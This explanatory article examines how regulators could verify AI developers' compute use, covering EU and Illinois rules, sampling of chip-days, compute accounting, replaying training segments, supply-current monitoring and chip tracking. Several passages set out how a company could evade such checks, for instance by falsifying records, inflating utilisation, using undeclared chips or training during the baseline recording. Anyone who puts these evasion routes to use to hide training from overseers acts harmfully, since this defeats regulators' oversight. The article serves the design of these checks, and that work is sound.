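Under European Commission guidelines, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, according to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025). Providers of such models have had legal duties in the European Union since August 2025. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's website.

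On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports that the Commission can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web, it can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

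The Commission could presumably use these powers to ask for compute records, but it needs staff who can check them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report from the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies behind the most advanced AI models. Its law, SB 315, requires annual audits and sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York also regulate these developers but do not require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI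 Safety Law*, 2026). The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move away from relying only on companies' own reports, but the law's audit is narrower than a nuclear inspection. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework and does not judge what a model can do or whether the safeguards are good enough.

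Suppose a company's framework promises safety tests for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An auditor could find a test report for every model on the company's list and still miss a model that was not on it. To find that model, the auditor would have to compare the list with how the company had used its chips. None of these accounts of the European and American rules mentions random checks of chip-hours or operating records.

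Some of the groundwork for auditing AI compute records already exists. Illinois requires developers to keep unredacted versions of certain information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. INFCIRC/153 requires nuclear plants to keep their records for at least five years.

### From containers to chip-days

A natural unit for sampling is the chip-day, meaning one chip's work on one day. The steps of a nuclear inspection then have these counterparts:

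| Nuclear inspection | AI computing | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Itemized list of containers | List of chip-days, each with a chip, a date and a declared job | Nobody can visit a chip-day once it is over |
| Stratum of similar containers | Chip-days on one type of chip doing one type of work | Software updates can change the speed within a stratum |
| Goal amount, such as 8 kg of plutonium | Size of the hidden run, such as 10^26 operations | The amount that matters changes with technology |
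| Source document, such as a weighing slip | Activity log, code, data and saved weights | Perfect copies cost almost nothing |
| Inspector's own measurement | Repeating part of the job, or measuring power or network traffic | Repeating a job does not show when or where it first ran |
| Material unaccounted for | Available chip-hours minus those the declared work explains | The result depends on how efficiently the chips ran |

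Chips are separate, countable items, like finished fuel assemblies, so chip accounts should balance exactly. Chip-hours are more like powder, because inspectors have to estimate how many a given job needed.

Cloud companies usually bill customers by the chip-hour. If a customer also has to report its use, a rented chip-hour should appear in two companies' books, like a shipment between two plants. When a company trains models on its own chips, there is no second company with a record of the use.

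Baker and colleagues built their scheme on the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is correct if each declared job ran as described. It is complete if the declared chips ran no other large jobs and no large groups of chips went undeclared. Inspectors also have to decide whether an honestly declared job breaks a rule. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will target the weakest of these checks, so the whole system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest check.

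### Finding a hidden run among 36.5 million chip-days

The figures in this example are the author's own arithmetic and describe no real company. A company declares 100,000 chips and gives inspectors one record per chip per day for a year, 36.5 million in total. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day.

The company secretly trains a model with 10^26 operations and falsifies the records for the chips involved. The run takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 7.9% of the total. By the calculation used for the fuel plant's containers, a random sample of 37 records has just under a 5% chance (0.921^37) of missing the run.

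Smaller runs need much larger samples:

| Hidden run (operations) | Chip-days it takes | Share of all chip-days | Records to check for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 7.9% | 37 |
| 10^25 | 289,000 | 0.79% | 377 |
| 10^24 | 28,900 | 0.079% | 3,778 |
| 10^23 | 2,890 | 0.0079% | About 37,800 |

A sample of 37 is much smaller than the 470 containers at the fuel plant because the hidden run accounts for so much of the company's work. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^23 operations would take only a thousandth as many chip-days, so inspectors would have to check about a thousand times as many records.

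These numbers assume that inspectors can tell for certain whether a record is true. If their check detected only half of the false records it was used on, checking 37 records would give a detection probability of 78%. The check might also miss small defects. If it detected a false record only when at least a quarter of the day's work was undeclared, the company could do undeclared work for a fifth of the day on about 40% of all chip-days. Checking individual records would then reveal nothing, however many the inspectors picked.

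The sample also has to cover the whole year. The company could finish the hidden run in about 96 days with 30,000 chips, so inspectors who visited on one random day and checked only what the chips were doing then would have at most a 26% chance of arriving during the run. Records let inspectors check earlier days, provided the company could not have changed the records since.

Different types of chip need separate strata. Suppose half the chips perform 1.5 × 10^14 operations a second and the other half 6.5 × 10^14, so that the average is unchanged. The hidden run takes only 4.9% of all chip-days if it uses the faster chips, so checking 37 records drawn from the whole list detects it 84% of the time. Checking 31 records from the faster chips and eight from the slower ones restores the 95% chance of detection.

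The company could also run the job on chips it never declared. It would need about 7,900 of them for a year. Their chip-days would not be on the list, so sampling the list could not find the run.

### Balancing the chip-hours

If the company spreads the hidden work too thinly for individual checks, inspectors can still compare the chip-hours available with those that the declared work explains. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In one version, inspectors count the operations in the declared jobs and work out how many chip-hours they should have taken:

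chip-hours explained = declared operations / (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that goes into useful operations. Suppose the maximum in the example is 10^15 operations a second and utilisation is 40%. The company has 876 million chip-hours. If it omits the 10^26-operation run from its declaration, the declared work accounts for about 807 million chip-hours, and about 69 million are unaccounted for.

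But an honest company whose chips ran at 37% would have a gap of 66 million chip-hours by the same calculation. A dishonest company whose declared work ran at 43.5% while inspectors assumed 40% could account for all 876 million chip-hours and still have about 70 million free for a secret run.

Utilisation is hard to estimate because it ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software. Inspectors could assume a high value so that nobody gains hidden capacity by being efficient, but then honest companies with slower software could not explain all their chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping those companies become more efficient, perhaps with compensation, and having inspectors estimate what is achievable in practice instead of assuming an extreme value.

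A wrong estimate of utilisation acts as a systematic error. In the example, with a false alarm probability of 5% and normally distributed errors, the balance would detect a hidden run with these probabilities:

| Standard deviation of the balance, as a share of available chip-hours | Run of 10^26 | Run of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99% | 20% |
| 2% | 99% | 11% |
| 5% | 48% | 7% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |

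As the company adds chips, the balance becomes less useful for finding a run of a given size, just as MUF does at a large reprocessing plant.

Inspectors could also use electricity meters to estimate how many operations the chips performed. They would multiply the energy the chips used by the number of operations per unit of energy, which depends on the kind of job, the clock speed and the cooling, among other things. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, when throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. They think inspectors may be able to model such effects with small errors for a given job, but nobody can yet convert an energy reading directly into operations.

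### Repeating parts of a declared run

Inspectors also need to know whether a declared job is genuine, since a company could invent one to account for chip-hours it spent on something else. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early method for checking this. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The company would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights from various stages. Inspectors would choose chips at random and check that the training recorded in the transcript would produce their snapshots. Shavit presented this as a high-level design with several unsolved problems.

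Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so under later proposals inspectors would repeat only samples of it. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could start from one saved copy of the weights, repeat the training up to the next copy, and compare the result with that copy. Suppose a run has 10,000 such segments and the company has falsified 5% of them. Repeating 59 random segments would give a 95% chance of including at least one false segment and would use about 0.6% of the run's compute.

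If only one segment were false, repeating 59 segments would have a 0.6% chance of including it. This can matter because someone who joined parts of two genuine runs would leave a discrepancy only where the parts meet. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, in addition to repeating a few segments, which needs much more. For example, a model usually fits the data it was just trained on better than other data, and inspectors can test for this at each stage.

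An honest repetition of a computation may not give exactly the same result. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end with different but equally valid weights. Starting both runs from the same saved copy of the weights removes that problem, but chips can still round numbers differently or add them in a different order. Inspectors therefore need to allow some difference between results, and choosing how much involves the same trade-off as setting an alarm threshold at a nuclear plant.

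Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible for inference. Companies would have to record their random settings, repeat whole batches of requests together and use whole-number arithmetic. They estimate that storing the necessary data would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model.

The company must not be able to change its records after it learns which segments the inspectors have chosen. Proposals would prevent this by having the company hand over hashes of its files first. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. Inspectors can therefore confirm later that the company has not replaced the files, without needing to see the contents in the meantime. Nuclear plants do something similar when they send time-stamped declarations to a mailbox before an inspection.

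*OVIG* (2026) applies this kind of sampling to companies that pay somebody else to train an existing model further. The provider commits to the final weights and the evidence before a random draw decides which training intervals the auditors will repeat. The method accepts small numerical differences between types of hardware. It does not cover attacks on the optimizer state, the stored values that training software uses to calculate each step.

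*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the customer repeats recorded blocks of training or inference inside protected hardware, which keeps the provider's model secret. The customer can check many blocks at once because each depends only on the values at its edges. The provider produces the hashes, just as a nuclear operator produces its own weighing slips. A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but the customer must repeat the calculation to confirm that its contents were right.

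Mathematical proofs that every step was correct could in principle replace sampling, but they require far more computing. Baker and colleagues estimate that one such method, applied to inference with a fairly small language model, takes about 500,000 times as much computing as the inference itself.

### Evidence from outside the chips

Rerunning a recorded job shows that the record is plausible, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for unreported work, inspectors need measurements that do not depend on the company's own logs.

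*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic into and out of a data centre with a device that hashes and time-stamps it. The company would later have to show that its declared jobs match the recorded traffic. This addresses undeclared work, but not whether the declared jobs comply with the rules.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system built around the same idea. Either the chips or special network equipment would produce the hashes. The company would then take the original data to a neutral data centre that the parties had built and secured together. Computers there would test the data against the agreed rules and release only the result.

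Harack and colleagues think rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be within a few years of serious effort. They estimate that external devices might need as little as several months of focused work, whereas new chip features would take years to reach enough data centres. Baker and colleagues are also optimistic in the long run but warn that violators could probably get around both approaches until the technology improves substantially.

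*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports one of the few experiments in this area. Kimpson used a coil to measure the electric current supplied to a GPU, the type of chip most AI developers use, and recorded 23.4 hours of data while the chip was idle, training or running inference. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the data from permitted work (inference and idling) and tested whether training would stand out.

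The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. If the episodes are independent, detecting all 188 is strong evidence that the miss rate for such episodes is below about 1.6%.

Kimpson also reports one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A single alarm gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but the same rate across 100,000 chips would mean about 270,000 false alarms a day. Even a sample of 37 honest chip-days would produce about 100. Inspectors would have to set a stricter threshold, which might let some hidden training through, or find a quick way to resolve alarms.

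The method also depends on the recording of permitted work that inspectors use to fit the model. When this recording left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so inspectors would easily notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, training could be fitted as permitted work, and the monitor could then miss it without producing an unusual number of alarms. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem if an operator has tampered with the scale they use. A company that openly trains some models and hides others would be harder to monitor, because training would no longer be a warning sign.

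### Where computing differs from uranium

If someone takes uranium from a container, an inspector can still measure the shortage months later unless the material has been replaced. A hidden training run leaves the chips unchanged, so inspectors who count them afterwards will find none missing. They can't measure what the chips did earlier unless a trustworthy device recorded it at the time. A break in monitoring is therefore more serious at a data centre than at a uranium store.

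The product of a training run is also harder to trace than plutonium. Plutonium must be stored somewhere, and moving or processing it can leave particles behind. A company can copy a model's weights to another data centre and delete the original. Shavit notes that once somebody has trained a model in violation of a rule, others could copy it without detection and run it on ordinary consumer chips.

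A company can easily produce false digital records in large numbers. An inspector at the fuel plant can check a false slip by weighing the container it describes, but a log entry for a past chip-day describes nothing that can still be weighed. A company could also submit the same genuine job twice to account for twice as many chip-hours. Inspectors can search for duplicates, but they also need meters or network records to show how many chip-hours the company must account for.

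The goal amount is less stable in AI too. The IAEA can keep its goal amount at 8 kg of plutonium for decades because the amount needed for a bomb changes little. In AI, better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability. If developers learned to build the same model with half the operations, inspectors in the example would have to look for a run of 5 × 10^25 operations and check 75 records instead of 37. If the company also doubled its chips, they would have to check about 150. Baker and colleagues think that limiting compute cannot prevent a given level of AI ability indefinitely, but that checks on the largest runs would give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences.

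Secrecy is also a greater obstacle in AI audits than in nuclear inspections. A nuclear inspector can weigh a drum without learning how to build the plant, but an inspector repeating a training run needs the code, data and weights, which are a company's most valuable secrets and may matter to national security. Most proposals therefore keep people away from the data and have a protected computer report only whether the company has passed.

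Both sides then have to trust the computer. The company worries that the computer will leak secrets, while the inspectors worry that somebody has altered it to approve everything. Harack and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They favour simpler external devices, which both sides could build together or test. Human inspectors could still step in when an automatic test gave an unclear result, but the company would then have to reveal more.

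### Chips that nobody declared

Baker's 2023 study found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear inspection systems. But AI inspectors who relied on companies' lists of their own chips would repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq, where it relied on what the government declared.

Counting chips could help because few factories make the most advanced ones. Shavit proposed tracking each chip from the factory, so that the number produced would have to equal the number in declared data centres plus those in transit, in storage or scrapped. Inspectors could check the company's list the way they check an inventory of containers. If 7,900 of the 100,000 listed chips had gone to a secret site, inspectors who looked for 37 random serial numbers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

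The total has to be very accurate. If a country had two million such chips, the 7,900 needed for a run of 10^26 operations in a year would be 0.4% of them, and the 790 needed for 10^25 would be 0.04%. Operators could hide either amount by exaggerating how many chips they had scrapped, much as they can hide missing uranium by exaggerating waste. Inspectors would have to see the broken chips or keep the parts that identify them.

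Older chips are a problem because nobody tracked them from the start. In 2023 Shavit wrote that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. Older chips will matter less as newer ones become faster, but until then they limit how small a run inspectors can reliably rule out.

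Inspectors cannot follow every small computer either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests first excluding equipment that could not support a large training run and then checking the rest. That works only if developers need large groups of chips in one place. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume instead that companies will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, in which case small data centres would need checks too.

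Other evidence would have to come from people and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and that people who build data centres or supply equipment may also notice something. They propose regular private meetings between employees and inspectors so that an employer could not tell who had reported a violation. They do not know how well this would work against a government that chose loyal staff and told each of them very little. As with secret nuclear plants, nobody can reliably estimate how likely such sources are to reveal a violation.
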